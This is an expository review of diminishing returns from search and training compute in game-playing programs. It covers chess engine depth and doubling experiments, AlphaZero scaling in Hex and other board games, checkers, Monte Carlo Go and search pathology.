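In 1985, Newborn proposed a less demanding test that requires no games. A program searches a position to one ply, then two, and so on, and the experimenter records the depths at which its choice of best move changes. If later choices are usually better than earlier ones, it is worth searching to depths where the choice often changes. Newborn ran the test with Belle on 447 positions, searching up to 11 plies, and the results agreed closely with those of Thompson's matches.

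In 1997 Newborn and Robert Hyatt repeated the test with Hyatt's program Crafty, on 347 positions and up to 14 plies. Surprisingly, the rate at which Crafty switched to a new move hardly fell as it searched deeper, staying at about 15 to 17 percent of positions at each depth from 9 to 14 plies. Heinz got the same result from his own program, DarkThought, and later extended the search to 16 plies, where the rate was still about 15 percent.

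The test counts changes without measuring how much each one improves the program's play, so it doesn't show that the sixteenth ply is worth as much as the tenth. Two moves of almost equal value can swap places at every ply without affecting the result of the game, and a program may choose moves well enough at 14 plies that most of its remaining changes are of this kind. A steady rate of change is therefore compatible with Fritz's shrinking gains.

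The rate at which deeper search finds a new best move is not always steady. In *The law of diminishing returns*, Schröder (2002) published counts collected by his program Rebel. From 16 plies on, Rebel found a new best move less than 2 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for DarkThought. Part of the gap may come from the choice of positions. Crafty and DarkThought searched a set list, whereas Rebel counted whatever positions it was searching. A program reaches 16 plies most easily in simple positions, where the best move has little reason to change.

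Guid and Bratko (2007) ran the test on a much larger scale, using more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games and the programs Crafty, Rybka and Shredder. The rate at which returns diminished depended on the values of the positions and the quality of the program's evaluation function, among other things. A rate measured with one program on one set of positions therefore does not apply to chess in general, and the self-play matches are better evidence of how much strength a program gains from deeper search.

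### Doubling the compute directly

Later experimenters mostly doubled the number of nodes, the thinking time or the number of processors instead of counting plies. This gives the gain per doubling without assuming how much computation a ply takes.

One of the longest series comes from Houdini 3, a program of the early 2010s. The first doubling, from 2,000 to 4,000 nodes per move, added 303 points. The next nine added 280, 237, 208, 179, 156, 136, 134, 115 and 93, and the eleventh, to about 4 million nodes per move, added 79. On average, each gain was about an eighth smaller than the one before. Newborn's figure of 100 points per doubling is right for Houdini only at around a million nodes per move, and is far too low at much smaller node counts.

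Stockfish 8's returns diminished sooner than Houdini's. In a series from 2021, its gain fell below 70 points per doubling at about a million nodes per move, while Houdini's gain fell that low only beyond 4 million. At the top of the range, a copy of Stockfish 8 with 90 seconds on its clock beat a copy with 45 seconds by 14 points. The match lasted only 100 games, too few to distinguish 14 points from zero or from 40, so the small gain may not mark the start of a plateau.

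Weaker programs gain more from a doubling of computation. In the thread *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, a participant compares Komodo with Gaviota, a weaker program. Komodo gained 107 Elo points when its time per move rose from half a second to one second, and 81 when it rose from two seconds to four. Gaviota still gained about 125 points at its largest node counts, and more below about 28,000 nodes.

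The series for Komodo 9.3 in *Doubling of time control* has 3,000 games and starts with gains of 144 and 133 points. One participant argued that the later flattening proved "a fundamental flaw in the Elo model", because a program will clearly choose better moves with an hour to think than with a second. More time does lead to better moves, but diminishing returns are consistent with this because the gains stay above zero.

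Extra processors give a less direct measurement. In June 2020, fastgm, in *Elo gain by core doubling*, ran games of 10 seconds per side (plus a tenth of a second per move) on a machine with 64 processor cores. One copy of a program used twice as many *threads*, or parallel streams of calculation, as the other, and each pair played 3,000 games:

| Threads | Komodo 14 gain | Komodo 14 draws | Stockfish 11 gain | Stockfish 11 draws |
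|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 against 1 | 78 | 68% | 91 | 59% |
| 4 against 2 | 74 | 69% | 81 | 63% |
| 8 against 4 | 59 | 73% | 66 | 68% |
| 16 against 8 | 43 | 78% | 49 | 72% |
| 32 against 16 | 25 | 81% | 46 | 74% |
| 64 against 32 | 33 | 81% | 47 | 76% |
| 128 against 64 | 4 | 84% | 14 | 80% |

In the last row, Stockfish's speed rose by about half instead of doubling, because the machine had only 64 cores and each ran two threads. The apparent plateau there is therefore not a fair test of returns to doubling. The row above is more informative, and it shows a gain of 47 points from the step to 64 threads, about as much as from either of the two doublings before it.

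Adding threads also strengthens a program less than using the same compute for longer thinking, because threads partly duplicate one another's work. In games of 60 seconds per side, Stockfish gained 179 points from eight threads and 218 from eight times as much time. The programs in fastgm's matches had too little memory as well. Chess programs store the positions they have examined in a *hash table* to avoid searching them again. Stockfish's guidelines suggest 16 megabytes per thread for a 10-second game, or about a gigabyte for 64 threads, but the programs had 128 megabytes throughout. In tests with one thread and longer games, cutting the table to an eighth of its recommended size weakened Stockfish by about 11 points, so the shortage may explain a little of the flattening but not most of it.

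Draws explain more of the decline. Between the first row and the sixth, Stockfish's gain fell by 48 percent, but its ratio of wins to losses fell only from 4.3 to 3.5. Komodo's ratio fell further, from 5.3 to 3.0. Another forum member pointed out that Stockfish 11 had some *contempt* by default, meaning that it avoided draws even at some risk, while Komodo 14 had none. Contempt tends to increase the gains in matches like these, so Stockfish's lead in the table does not prove that it makes better use of extra processors.

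The simplest comparison varies only thinking time. In Stockfish's results, three doublings from 10 seconds per side added about 131 points each, a figure that combines two matches, and three doublings from 60 seconds added about 73 each. A smaller set of results, *time odds matches*, covers four doublings, from 1 second to 16. Komodo Dragon 2.5 gained 55, 47, 44 and 34 points. Stockfish 14 gained 37, 35, 15 and 27, and the rise at the end is most likely noise. Gains shrink in all of these series, but no well-measured gain reaches zero.

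### A logarithmic curve mistaken for flattening

An online commenter on Thompson's recollections was suspicious of claims that the returns had flattened. The commenter argued that Belle's strength might have kept rising with the logarithm of compute, and that practitioners might have mistaken this logarithmic curve for a plateau. People who make this mistake are likely to give up on faster hardware too early.

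The field's terminology can make steady gains sound like a plateau. The forum participant who measured Gaviota wrote that it reached "saturation" at about 125 points per doubling. Here the word means that the gain per doubling had stopped changing, not that the program had stopped improving.

The objection does not work against Thompson's matches, though, because he measured strength against depth. If each extra ply multiplies the work by the same factor, depth is already a logarithmic scale of work, so a falling gain per ply would depart from a logarithmic law. Fritz 6 played enough games to establish such a fall, but Belle played too few, so the commenter may still be right that Belle's strength rose in a straight line with depth.

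The gain per ply can fall even if the gain per doubling of computing power stays constant, because later plies may need a smaller increase in computation. In Fritz's matches, the gain per ply fell by half between seven plies and twelve. For Fritz to have gained the same from every doubling, the factor by which each ply multiplied the work would have had to fall from, say, 6 to about 2.4, so that each ply took half as many doublings. That is a big change over five plies, but modern programs do change in this direction. In a search of the starting position, Stockfish 17 multiplied its nodes by about 1.9 per ply up to depth 9, by 1.6 from depth 9 to 18, and by only 1.3 from depth 18 to 36. Even if it gained the same from every doubling, its gain per ply would shrink by more than half.

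This makes it hard to test the logarithmic law with Stockfish's ply-by-ply results. Converting them to gains per doubling requires node counts, and the published counts come from one search of one position. With the counts for Stockfish 17, the gain falls from about 219 points per doubling between depths 9 and 13 to about 73 between depths 13 and 18, but with the counts for Stockfish 18, it rises from 122 to 175.

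The experiments that double nodes or time directly avoid this problem, and they count against the logarithmic law. If Houdini had kept gaining 303 points per doubling, its eleven doublings would have added 3,333 points, but they added 1,920. Stockfish's gains from extra time also shrank. These chess programs therefore get diminishing returns from search, measured in Elo, and the choice of axis does not explain them. Draws account for a share of the decline that varies widely from program to program.

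It is less clear that the curves bend because the programs have little room left to improve. If that were the main reason, a much stronger program should gain much less from the same extra time. The Stockfish project tested this by giving successive versions 20 percent more thinking time than their opponents. In matches against copies of themselves, Stockfish 5 gained 31 points, Stockfish 7 gained 33, Stockfish 15 gained 32 and Stockfish 17.1 gained 29, with margins of error between 4 and 10 points. In tournaments between versions, at 5 seconds per side, the newer ones gained less. On lopsided openings, for example, the gain fell by about a third, from 38 points for Stockfish 7 to about 25 for Stockfish 15. But Stockfish 15 was also 628 points stronger, and on Houdini's curve, an improvement that large from compute alone would cut the gain per doubling by more than half.

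## Returns to training compute

The chess experiments varied how long the same program searched. A program such as AlphaZero can also become stronger before the game starts, through longer training or a larger network. Jones's experiments with Hex are the most complete study of these returns, because he extended the curves to perfect play and could tell when he had reached it.

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides with a chain of stones. A game cannot end in a draw, so draws do not compress the ratings as they do in chess.

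### The compute frontier in Hex

Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. For each board, he plotted the *compute frontier*, the best rating any snapshot reached at each level of training compute. All seven frontiers have the same shape. With very little compute, the networks play no better than random. The rating then rises linearly with the logarithm of compute until it levels off at perfect play.

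Jones described this with a change-point formula, meaning one whose slope changes abruptly at certain points. On the rising part,

rating = a × log₁₀ C − b × s + c

where C is training compute, s is the width of the board, and a, b and c are constants. Perfect play has a rating of 0, so if the formula gives a positive number, the rating is 0. If it gives a number below the level of random play, the rating is that of random play, which is another straight line in s. Five fitted numbers therefore describe the frontiers of all seven boards.

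The slope a is about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute, or 150 per doubling. When Jones rated the networks by their games against a top agent instead, he got 600 per tenfold increase, so the slope is uncertain by perhaps a fifth.

A lead of 150 points means winning about 70 percent of games. Jones rounds this to two-thirds, the win rate in the Bradley–Terry lottery for a player with twice as many tickets as the opponent. He guesses that training amounts to collecting strategies at random and that the player with the best one wins, so each unit of compute works like a ticket. This would give 400 points per tenfold increase in compute, somewhat less than he measured.

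Each step up in board size multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by seven and the compute needed to rise above random play by four. At 500 points per tenfold increase in compute, a factor of seven corresponds to about 420 points. A network on the rising part of the curve is therefore about 420 points further from perfect play than one trained with the same compute on the next smaller board. The six steps from 3×3 to 9×9 multiply the compute needed for perfect play by about 120,000.

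This regularity lets researchers forecast the results of large experiments from small ones. Jones fitted the formula to only the smaller boards and compared its predictions with the frontiers he had measured on larger ones. The error shrank roughly exponentially as he included more small boards. A forecaster could therefore have estimated the slope of the 9×9 curve, and the point where it would stop rising, without training any networks on that board.

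### Single runs and perfect play

The curves for individual networks look quite different from the frontier. A single network's rating follows an S-shape as training continues, rising slowly, then steeply, then levelling off, often well short of perfect play. A larger network uses more compute per training step, so at first it lags behind a smaller one that has had the same total compute, and it overtakes once the smaller network has levelled off. The frontier keeps rising because successively larger networks take the lead, so the plateaus of single runs are limits of the method.

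The frontier itself levels off at perfect play, which is a game ceiling. Jones could identify this ceiling because MoHex, a Hex program, plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. He set the zero of his rating scale at MoHex's level and used matches of 128 games to check whether a network had reached it. If two players score equally over 128 games, their true difference is very probably less than about 60 Elo points. A network that matches MoHex may therefore still fall slightly short of perfect play, but no future algorithm or computer can improve on it by more than about 60 points.

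Jones showed that the plateau was the game's ceiling by comparing it with MoHex, an independent standard of perfect play. Without that comparison, the same data could have meant that AlphaZero's training method stops working at a certain level and that a better method would go further.

### Exchanging training for search

Jones also let the trained snapshots search between 1 and 512 nodes per move. He found that a network trained with ten times more compute needed only about a fifteenth as much search compute to reach the same rating. Training happens once, but search is repeated on every move, so a program that will play many games uses less compute overall if more of it goes into training.

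More training can replace search only until the search is down to one node. The range from 1 node to 512 spans a little more than two factors of 15, which corresponds to a roughly 200-fold change in training compute. Jones's data do not show whether the same rate would hold for a search of a million nodes.

A fixed snapshot's rating also follows an S-shaped curve as search compute increases. Fogelson and colleagues cite Jones for the claim that Elo "eventually plateaus in inference compute" (their term for search compute) in various games. They conclude that Elo is a "meek" measure of search, meaning that a rival whose search budget grows more slowly eventually catches up in Elo.

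Jones's figure does not support such a broad conclusion. It covers only one game, though on several board sizes, and ends at 512 nodes. A strong network's curve flattens at zero Elo because the network is already playing perfectly and cannot improve. The frontier for training compute flattens at zero for the same reason, yet Fogelson and colleagues do not conclude from this that Elo is meek in training compute.

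A weaker network's curve may flatten below zero, but this is evidence only about that network over a limited range of node counts. In principle, a tree search that keeps trying every move will eventually find the best one, however weak the network, so the curve must reach zero with enough nodes, although the number needed might be impractically large. Whether the curve stays flat beyond 512 nodes has not been tested.

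### Connect Four and Pentago

In 2022 Neumann and Gros repeated the exercise with two other games. In Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns and try to line up four. In Pentago, they place marbles on a 6×6 board, rotate a quarter of the board on every turn, and try to line up five. Neumann and Gros trained each size of network six times and rated 1,326 agents for Connect Four and 714 for Pentago.

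In both Connect Four and Pentago, the frontier rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute until it approached perfect play. Comparison with a solver, a program that works out the best move exactly, confirmed this for Connect Four. On a plot of rating against network size, the line bent only once the agents were within ten points of the solver. The Pentago reference was slightly less reliable because it played only the first 17 plies perfectly, from a four-terabyte database, and could still make mistakes later in the game. For those later moves it relied on the study's own strongest agent, given ten times its usual search.

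Two checks make the straight lines more convincing. Averaging over the six runs of each size, instead of building a frontier from the best of many runs, left the slope almost unchanged, which suggests that lucky runs don't explain it. Neumann and Gros also tested whether similar programs share weaknesses that distort their ratings when they play each other. They made a set of Connect Four opponents of different strengths by adding randomness to the solver's choices, and rated the networks only on games against those opponents. The gain from a larger network was nearly the same.

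The slope, though, was less than half that in Hex, at 66 points per doubling of compute compared with 150. Neumann and Gros do not know why. The games differ, and so do the networks, since Jones increased both depth and width whereas Neumann and Gros varied only width. A forecaster can reasonably expect a straight line in a new board game, but will have to measure its slope.

Neumann and Gros also worked out how large a network should be for a given amount of compute. If networks of every size train until they stop improving, strength grows as N^0.88, where N is the number of parameters. That is about 106 Elo points per doubling of network size. Along the compute frontier, strength grows as C^0.55. If both rules hold for the networks on the frontier, N^0.88 must grow in step with C^0.55, so

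N grows as C^(0.55/0.88), or about C^0.62

The best use of ten times more compute is to make the network about four times larger and train it for longer. Networks that achieved the best performance for a given amount of compute were still improving at that point in training. A developer with a fixed compute budget should therefore train a larger network and stop before its performance levels off.

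If this trend holds for AlphaZero and its predecessor AlphaGo Zero, which played only Go, their networks were up to 100 times too small for the compute used to train them. Both programs' training curves end in long tails with little improvement, as expected from undersized networks, so those tails may be single-run plateaus like the ones in Hex. But the estimate extrapolates from tiny networks and simple games to Go and chess, and AlphaZero's network had a different design. Neumann and Gros leave open whether the trend extends that far, and this remains untested.

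DeepMind may also have had good reason to prefer a smaller network, which evaluates positions faster and so lets the program search more of them in a given time. When Neumann and Gros gave all their Connect Four agents the same compute per move, larger networks played better only up to a certain size, beyond which the agents could run too few search steps. That size was larger when the agents had more compute per move.

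### When larger networks play worse

In some games, increasing the network's size past a certain point makes the program weaker. Neumann and Gros found this in Oware, an African game in which players capture seeds from each other's pits, and later in checkers. Ratings rose with network size as usual and then fell sharply. Approaching perfect play would make ratings level off, but it would not explain the fall.

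Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, look for the cause in how often each position occurs. Ranked from most to least common, the positions in AlphaZero's games have frequencies that follow *Zipf's law*, as word frequencies in a text do. The frequency of the position of rank n is proportional to 1/n^α, with α between about 0.8 and 1 in Connect Four and Pentago. With α = 1, the hundredth most common position occurs a hundredth as often as the most common one. The pattern arises mainly because the game tree branches. All games start from the same position and then diverge, so even random play produces roughly the same pattern.

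AlphaZero's networks learn common positions best. This is surprising because common positions tend to come early in the game, when more is left to calculate and a conventional search takes far longer to solve them. Larger networks are also accurate on rarer positions. This resembles a theory of language models in which a network learns separate pieces of knowledge in order of how often they are needed. If each piece takes up a fixed amount of the network's capacity and the frequencies follow Zipf's law, performance improves smoothly and predictably as the network grows.

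To test the connection, Neumann and Gros varied the randomness with which trained Connect Four agents chose their moves. The distribution of positions and the gain from larger networks changed together. They restricted the comparison to settings at which the agents were just as likely as before to choose an optimal move, so worse play does not explain the result. However, the relationship was not the straight line that the language-model theory predicts, and nobody yet has a complete theory that derives Elo gains from position frequencies.

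In Oware and checkers, unlike the other two games, players remove pieces from the board. Many games reach the same few endings, so some late positions are among the most common of all. In Oware, late positions make up more than 80 percent of the positions ranked beyond about 160th in frequency. The larger networks became better at these endings and worse at openings. The improvement matters less than the decline, because even a search without a good network can usually find the right move in a simple ending.

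The largest Oware network learned the openings at first, then lost some of that knowledge as training continued. Neumann and Gros suggest that the correct evaluation of an opening keeps changing as the players improve, while a nearly finished game has the same result whoever plays it. The network would then have to keep relearning openings, and might forget them while retaining the endings. This explanation is tentative. Removing all late positions from the training data did not solve the problem, and the evidence from checkers is harder to interpret.

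Oware agents trained with different settings reached higher ratings, so the first set had hit a limit of its training method, some way below perfect play. It is less clear why the first set's strength fell.

### Forecasts in single-player games

Single-player games have no opponent, so researchers usually measure progress by the score, which may rise unevenly for reasons that have little to do with the learning method. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) gives the example of StarPilot, a shooting game. A player needs some skill at aiming and dodging to score 5 or 10, but not much more to reach 15 or 20. A plot of score against compute would therefore show a burst of progress caused by the scoring rules.

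They replaced the score with *intrinsic performance*, the least training compute with which any network in a family reaches that score. If the cheapest way to score 15 takes 10^15 operations, every network that scores 15 has an intrinsic performance of 10^15. They found that

I^(−β) = (N_c / N)^α_N + (E_c / E)^α_E

where I is intrinsic performance, N is the size of the network, E is the number of interactions with the game, and the other symbols are fitted constants. The formula also accounts for plateaus in single runs. As training continues, E grows and the second term shrinks towards zero, but the first stays the same because the size of the network is fixed. Performance approaches a limit that only a larger network can raise.

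Intrinsic performance cannot show whether the frontier is flattening, because by definition it doubles whenever compute doubles along the frontier, even if the score has almost stopped rising. Hilton and colleagues acknowledge that without a measure that naturally varies smoothly, they cannot extrapolate to performance levels that nobody has reached.

Hilton and colleagues found such a measure in two of their games. In CoinRun, where the player either collects a coin or fails, the ratio of failures to successes fell by a factor of about 2.5 for every tenfold increase in compute on the easy setting, and about 3 on the hard one. In a one-on-one version of the battle game Dota 2, a rating similar to Elo rose smoothly but departed from the fitted line at the highest ratings. They suspect that their family of networks has a maximum rating, but they had too little data at high ratings to test this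 or to decide which formula to use.

In *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games* (2023), Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues trained networks to play NetHack, a 1987 dungeon game that is very hard for AI systems. The networks learned by imitating AutoAscend, a hand-written program that scores about 17,000 points. The researchers fitted curves to runs of up to 5 × 10^18 operations, used them to predict the results of training on 40 billion and 55 billion examples, and then trained new networks to check the predictions.

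The network's error in predicting AutoAscend's moves matched the forecast curve almost perfectly, and the game scores came out slightly higher than predicted. Tuyls and colleagues think a better training schedule in the new runs may explain the difference. Their best network scored 7,784, compared with 4,504 for the best earlier method that learned only from recorded games.

However, the extrapolation was short. Tuyls and colleagues estimate compute as six operations per parameter for each training example. By that estimate, the test of prediction error used about seven times as much compute as the largest run used to fit the curves, and the two tests of game score used only about 1.5 and 3 times as much. Success at these ranges is weak evidence for a forecast that extends a thousand times beyond the data.

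Their fitted curve for the score also predicts a plateau well below AutoAscend's level. The formula is

score = 1 / (a × C^γ + b)

with γ negative, so the first term vanishes as compute grows and the score approaches 1/b. That limit comes from fitting the constant b to runs that had not reached it, which makes this another untested plateau. If it exists, it is probably a method limit. The networks saw less of the game's history and fewer of its details than AutoAscend used, and giving them more of either improved their predictions. Human players average about 127,000 points, so the game allows far higher scores.

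In seven of the eight Atari games that Tuyls and colleagues tested, the networks reached the score of the program they were imitating, and their scores levelled off there. This limit comes from imitation, because imitating a better program would raise it.

### The largest training runs

The networks in these studies are tiny compared with those in the most famous game-playing programs. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024), published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power in AI, lists models trained with more than 10^23 operations. The first two on the list were AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, the Go programs that DeepMind published in 2017. By the end of March 2024, the list had grown to 81 models, 69 of them language models, but included no later game-playing model.

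OpenAI Five, which played the full team version of Dota 2, came close. Epoch AI puts its training compute at 6.7 × 10^22 operations. (The same table gives AlphaZero only 1.1 × 10^20. Spread over nine hours and about 5,000 chips, that is less than a trillion operations per second per chip, far below what those chips could do, so the figure probably leaves out most of the self-play.)

On this evidence, until at least March 2024, nobody was known to have used more training compute on a single board or video game than DeepMind did in 2017. A larger effort could have gone unnoticed. Rahman and colleagues note that companies may train large models without announcing them, and Epoch AI says its *Data on AI Models*, updated in September 2025, is not exhaustive. Even the dataset's most reliable compute estimates may be wrong by a factor of three.

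AI developers had plenty of compute for larger runs. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 operations, at least 100 times the threshold the two Go programs had passed. The lack of larger game runs is therefore no evidence that more compute had stopped improving play.

Recent research has not extended the measured curves. In 2026, Fogelson and colleagues still relied on studies from 2021 and 2022 for the relationship between training compute and strength in games. Jones's largest runs used about 10^17 operations, compared with about 10^23 for AlphaGo Zero. If each step in board size kept requiring seven times more compute for perfect play, 10^23 operations would be enough for a Hex board of about 16×16. Nobody has tried this, and a flat curve on that board would be much harder to interpret because MoHex plays perfectly only up to 9×9.

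## Levelling off caused by the method

On small Hex boards, Jones's networks stopped improving because they had reached perfect play. Programs for checkers and Go seemed to stop improving while human players could still beat them, so perfect play cannot have been the reason. In both games, further progress came mostly from a change of method.

### Checkers

In August 1992 the checkers program Chinook became the first program to compete for a human world title. It lost to Marion Tinsley by four wins to two, with the remaining games drawn. In *A Re-examination of Brute-Force Search*, Schaeffer, Lu and colleagues (1993) argued that beyond some point deeper search is not worth the extra computation, and that checkers programs were close to that point. They called their evidence anecdotal. They also expected the problem to hold back chess programs, but Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in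 1997, helped by hardware that let it search deeper.

Chinook's team got further in checkers with *endgame databases*, which store the exact result of every position with only a few pieces left. Chinook had used them against Tinsley, and by 1994 they covered every position with up to eight pieces. Tinsley withdrew from a rematch that year because of illness after six draws, and the title passed to Chinook. Six draws are weak evidence that the program had overtaken him. A much stronger result came in 2007, when the team linked searches from the opening to a ten-piece database and proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

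The team had also run matches between versions of Chinook that searched to different depths, and reported diminishing returns. Fierz (2003), in *In chess we will reach diminishing returns just like in Checckers 1994*, objected that these matches had only 40 games each. He recalled margins of error of 5 or 6 percentage points, too wide for the results to be statistically significant. But when he ran much longer matches with his own checkers program, he also found diminishing returns, and his result was statistically significant.

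Fierz suspected that the databases caused the diminishing returns. Checkers players must capture whenever they can, so pieces disappear quickly and a search soon reaches positions in the database. By his rough estimate, a program can make a mistake only in the first 10 or 20 moves, and ten more plies of search might cut 20 risky moves to 10. In chess, the same ten plies would cut perhaps 100 risky moves to 90. If each risky move has a 1 percent chance of being a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake falls from 18 to 10 percent in checkers, but only from 63 to 60 percent in chess. If so, the checkers programs gained less from further search because they already made few mistakes. Fierz concluded that chess would not show diminishing returns if he was right. Self-play matches with Fritz 6 had already shown diminishing returns in chess in 2000, so they must have another cause there.

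### Random playouts in Go

Around 2010 the strongest Go programs used Monte Carlo tree search and judged positions by semi-random games, called *playouts*. Bourki, Chaslot and colleagues (2010), in *Scalability and Parallelization of Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, had the program MoGo play copies of itself that ran half as many simulations per move. Converted to Elo, the gains per doubling were:

| Doubling from | Win rate, 9×9 board | Elo gain, 9×9 | Win rate, 19×19 board | Elo gain, 19×19 |
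|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 simulations | 71.1% | 156 | 90.5% | 392 |
| 4,000 | 68.7% | 137 | 84.5% | 295 |
| 16,000 | 66.5% | 119 | 80.2% | 243 |
| 256,000 | 61.0% | 78 | 58.5% | 60 |

Draws cannot explain this decline, as they partly do in chess, because Go players normally rule them out by giving White a fractional number of extra points. On the full-size board, the gain per doubling fell by 85 percent over eight doublings but was still 60 rating points at the end, so returns were diminishing but had not yet reached a plateau. Schaefers found a similar start to the curve with another program, Gomorra. Doubling its simulations won it 86 percent of games at both 1,000 and 4,000 simulations per move, and 80 percent at 16,000.

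Bourki and colleagues attributed the levelling off mainly to bias in the playouts. More playouts reduce the random error in an average, but they do not correct a mistake that the playouts keep repeating. Huang and Müller, in *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods in Computer Go*, describe positions in which White has two groups of stones and wins because both are safe. An amateur could keep them alive, but random moves often kill them. If each group survives in 60 percent of playouts, both survive in only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 percent, so the program estimates that White will probably lose, although White is winning. Chance typically shifts that estimate by about 1.5 percentage points with 1,000 playouts and by 0.13 with 128,000, so the additional compute mostly makes a wrong estimate more precise.

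The program chooses its moves carefully inside the search tree, so the search can correct the error, but only if the tree grows deep enough to settle both fights. Huang and Müller tested this with leading programs from 2012 and 2013 on the small 9×9 board, doubling the playouts seven times from 1,000 to 128,000. They used 15 positions with two safe groups, and counted a program as correct if it put the losing side's chance of winning below a cut-off. With the cut-off at 30 percent, Fuego solved none of the positions, even with 128,000 playouts. Many programs did much better once Huang and Müller added a few stones to make one of the groups unconditionally safe, which left the search only one fight to settle.

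They also set 33 problems involving *seki*, a standoff in which neither player can safely capture the other's stones. More playouts helped most programs only slightly, though Aya improved from 27 correct answers to 32. Building knowledge of seki into the playouts mattered far more. Zen and Steenvreter, which had a lot of built-in Go knowledge, solved all 33 at their best, while Fuego, whose playouts had no knowledge of seki, failed about half. The limit therefore came from the particular playouts used, not from Monte Carlo search in general.

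In one of Bourki and colleagues' examples, more search made MoGo play worse. The position contained a *capturing race*, in which two groups of stones surround each other and the player who fills in the other group's free points first captures it. Black had already won the race and should have played elsewhere, as a beginner would know. MoGo did so every time with 1,000 simulations, but only 58 percent of the time with 30,000. The researchers added a special solver for these races, but with 30,000 simulations MoGo still got this position wrong about half the time or more.

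Richard Segal of IBM, who built a version of Fuego for supercomputers, took the argument furthest. He ran 1,000-game self-play experiments in which one copy of the program had twice as much time as the other. The gain shrank with each doubling. An exponential curve fitted to the results levelled off far below perfect play, and possibly below the strength of rival programs. He estimated that Fuego on its competition machine was already within 500 Elo points of its maximum.

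Nick Wedd (2011) replied on a computer-Go mailing list that shrinking gains need not approach a limit. Segal had already conceded much of this in the message Wedd was answering. Segal believed he could prove that a properly built Monte Carlo search eventually plays perfectly, but the known worst case takes an absurdly long time, given by a tower of exponents as tall as the tree is deep. He thought it might be impossible to tell a true limit from such slow improvement by fitting a curve. Whether Fuego's plateau was a true limit therefore remained untested, although the difference hardly mattered to anyone choosing hardware in 2011.

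Contests between programs showed that a better method could achieve what more hardware had not. At the 2009 Computer Olympiad, Zen on a single four-core machine defeated Fuego on ten eight-core machines and MoGo on twenty 32-core machines. Extra machines, like extra threads in chess, partly duplicate work, so the true handicap was smaller than the core counts imply. *FUEGO*, by Enzenberger, Müller and colleagues, gives a smaller example. A hand-built book of 9×9 openings added 60 to 70 Elo points to Fuego's strength in self-play, and the gain stayed roughly constant from 12 simulations per move to 48,000, so running 4,000 times as many simulations did not help Fuego find the moves in the book.

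### Neural networks in place of playouts

In 2016, AlphaGo reduced the bias with a neural network trained to estimate who was winning. It averaged the network's estimate with the result of a playout, and used another network to steer the search towards promising moves. A network can learn from finished games that a certain kind of group usually survives, even if random moves would often kill it. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero dropped the playouts. It beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0, and ran on 4 of Google's specialised chips during play, while the older program used 48.

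AlphaGo Zero's training run was among the largest of its time, so these programs did not need less compute overall. But their networks made them stronger at every level of search compute. Wang and colleagues, who later studied the Go program KataGo, judged that its network could compete with top professionals without search. Search could still add strength, however. *Practical Massively Parallel Monte-Carlo Tree Search Applied to Molecular Design* (2020) notes that AlphaGo running on many machines won 77 percent of its games against AlphaGo on one machine, a lead of about 210 Elo points. Nobody measured how much useful search the additional machines provided, so we can't calculate a gain per doubling from this figure.

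In Laskos's forum test, *The scaling of Deep Learning MCTS Go engines*, a neural-network version of the Go program Crazy Stone gained 168 rating points from doubled thinking time on a phone and 147 on a computer 10 to 12 times faster. Each match had only 80 games, so the true gain on the computer could be from about 70 to 240 points. The results are too noisy to show whether returns were shrinking, but they suggest that a program playing at a strong amateur level still gained a good deal from more time.

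### Searching with a learned model

AlphaZero's search relies on exact knowledge of the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which learns a model of the game from experience and searches inside that model. Given a position and a possible move, the model predicts the reward, the likely next moves and the eventual result. If these predictions are wrong, a deeper search may only explore lines of play that would not occur in the real game.

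In Go this did not happen within the range tested. MuZero was trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds, but the finished program kept improving as its searches lengthened to 10 seconds, and it matched AlphaZero, which searched with the true rules. On 57 Atari video games, MuZero's average score rose only slightly with more search and levelled off at about 100 simulations per move, twice the number used in training. Schrittwieser and colleagues observed this levelling-off directly for these trained networks, because they also tested much longer searches. The score stayed roughly level in those searches, with a slight decline.

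The cause of the levelling off in Atari is less certain. "Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model" suggests that MuZero's model was less accurate in Atari than in Go, but it reports a test with a perfect model only for Go. Search may also have less room to improve play in Atari, where there are far fewer possible moves and MuZero played well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the network's first choice. In Ms. Pac-Man, though, networks trained with more simulations per move improved faster, even though all of them used 50 simulations when tested. More search may therefore still help training after it has stopped improving play.

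### When deeper search makes play worse

In the early 1980s, Donald Beal, Dana Nau and Judea Pearl found artificial games in which a deeper minimax search chose worse moves, an effect researchers call *search pathology*. To see how it can arise, suppose an evaluation function mistakes a win for a loss, or a loss for a win, 10 percent of the time, and the program is evaluating a position that it wins whichever of two replies the opponent chooses. Scoring the position directly gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time. Searching one ply deeper means scoring the positions after both replies, and a mistake about either one makes the original position look lost. If the mistakes are independent, that happens 19 percent of the time.

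In other positions the same step removes errors, so whether depth helps depends on the mix of positions. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2024) summarises later work by Nau and others, who found that pathology is worst in games with many moves per position, a coarse evaluation function and little similarity between neighbouring positions. Neighbouring positions in real games usually resemble each other, and pathology is rare in those games, though Nau's group found it in some parts of chess and in variants of the board game Kalah.

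Nguyen and Ramanujan showed that Monte Carlo tree search can have the same problem. They generated artificial games in which a suboptimal move in a winning position loses with a fixed probability, the *critical rate*. For each setting, they used 500 games to compare how often the search chose a correct first move after 10 steps and after up to 100,000. At a critical rate of 1, where every suboptimal move loses, more search led to worse choices under all the settings they tried. At 0.9 the effect depended on the other settings, and at 0.5 it almost disappeared.

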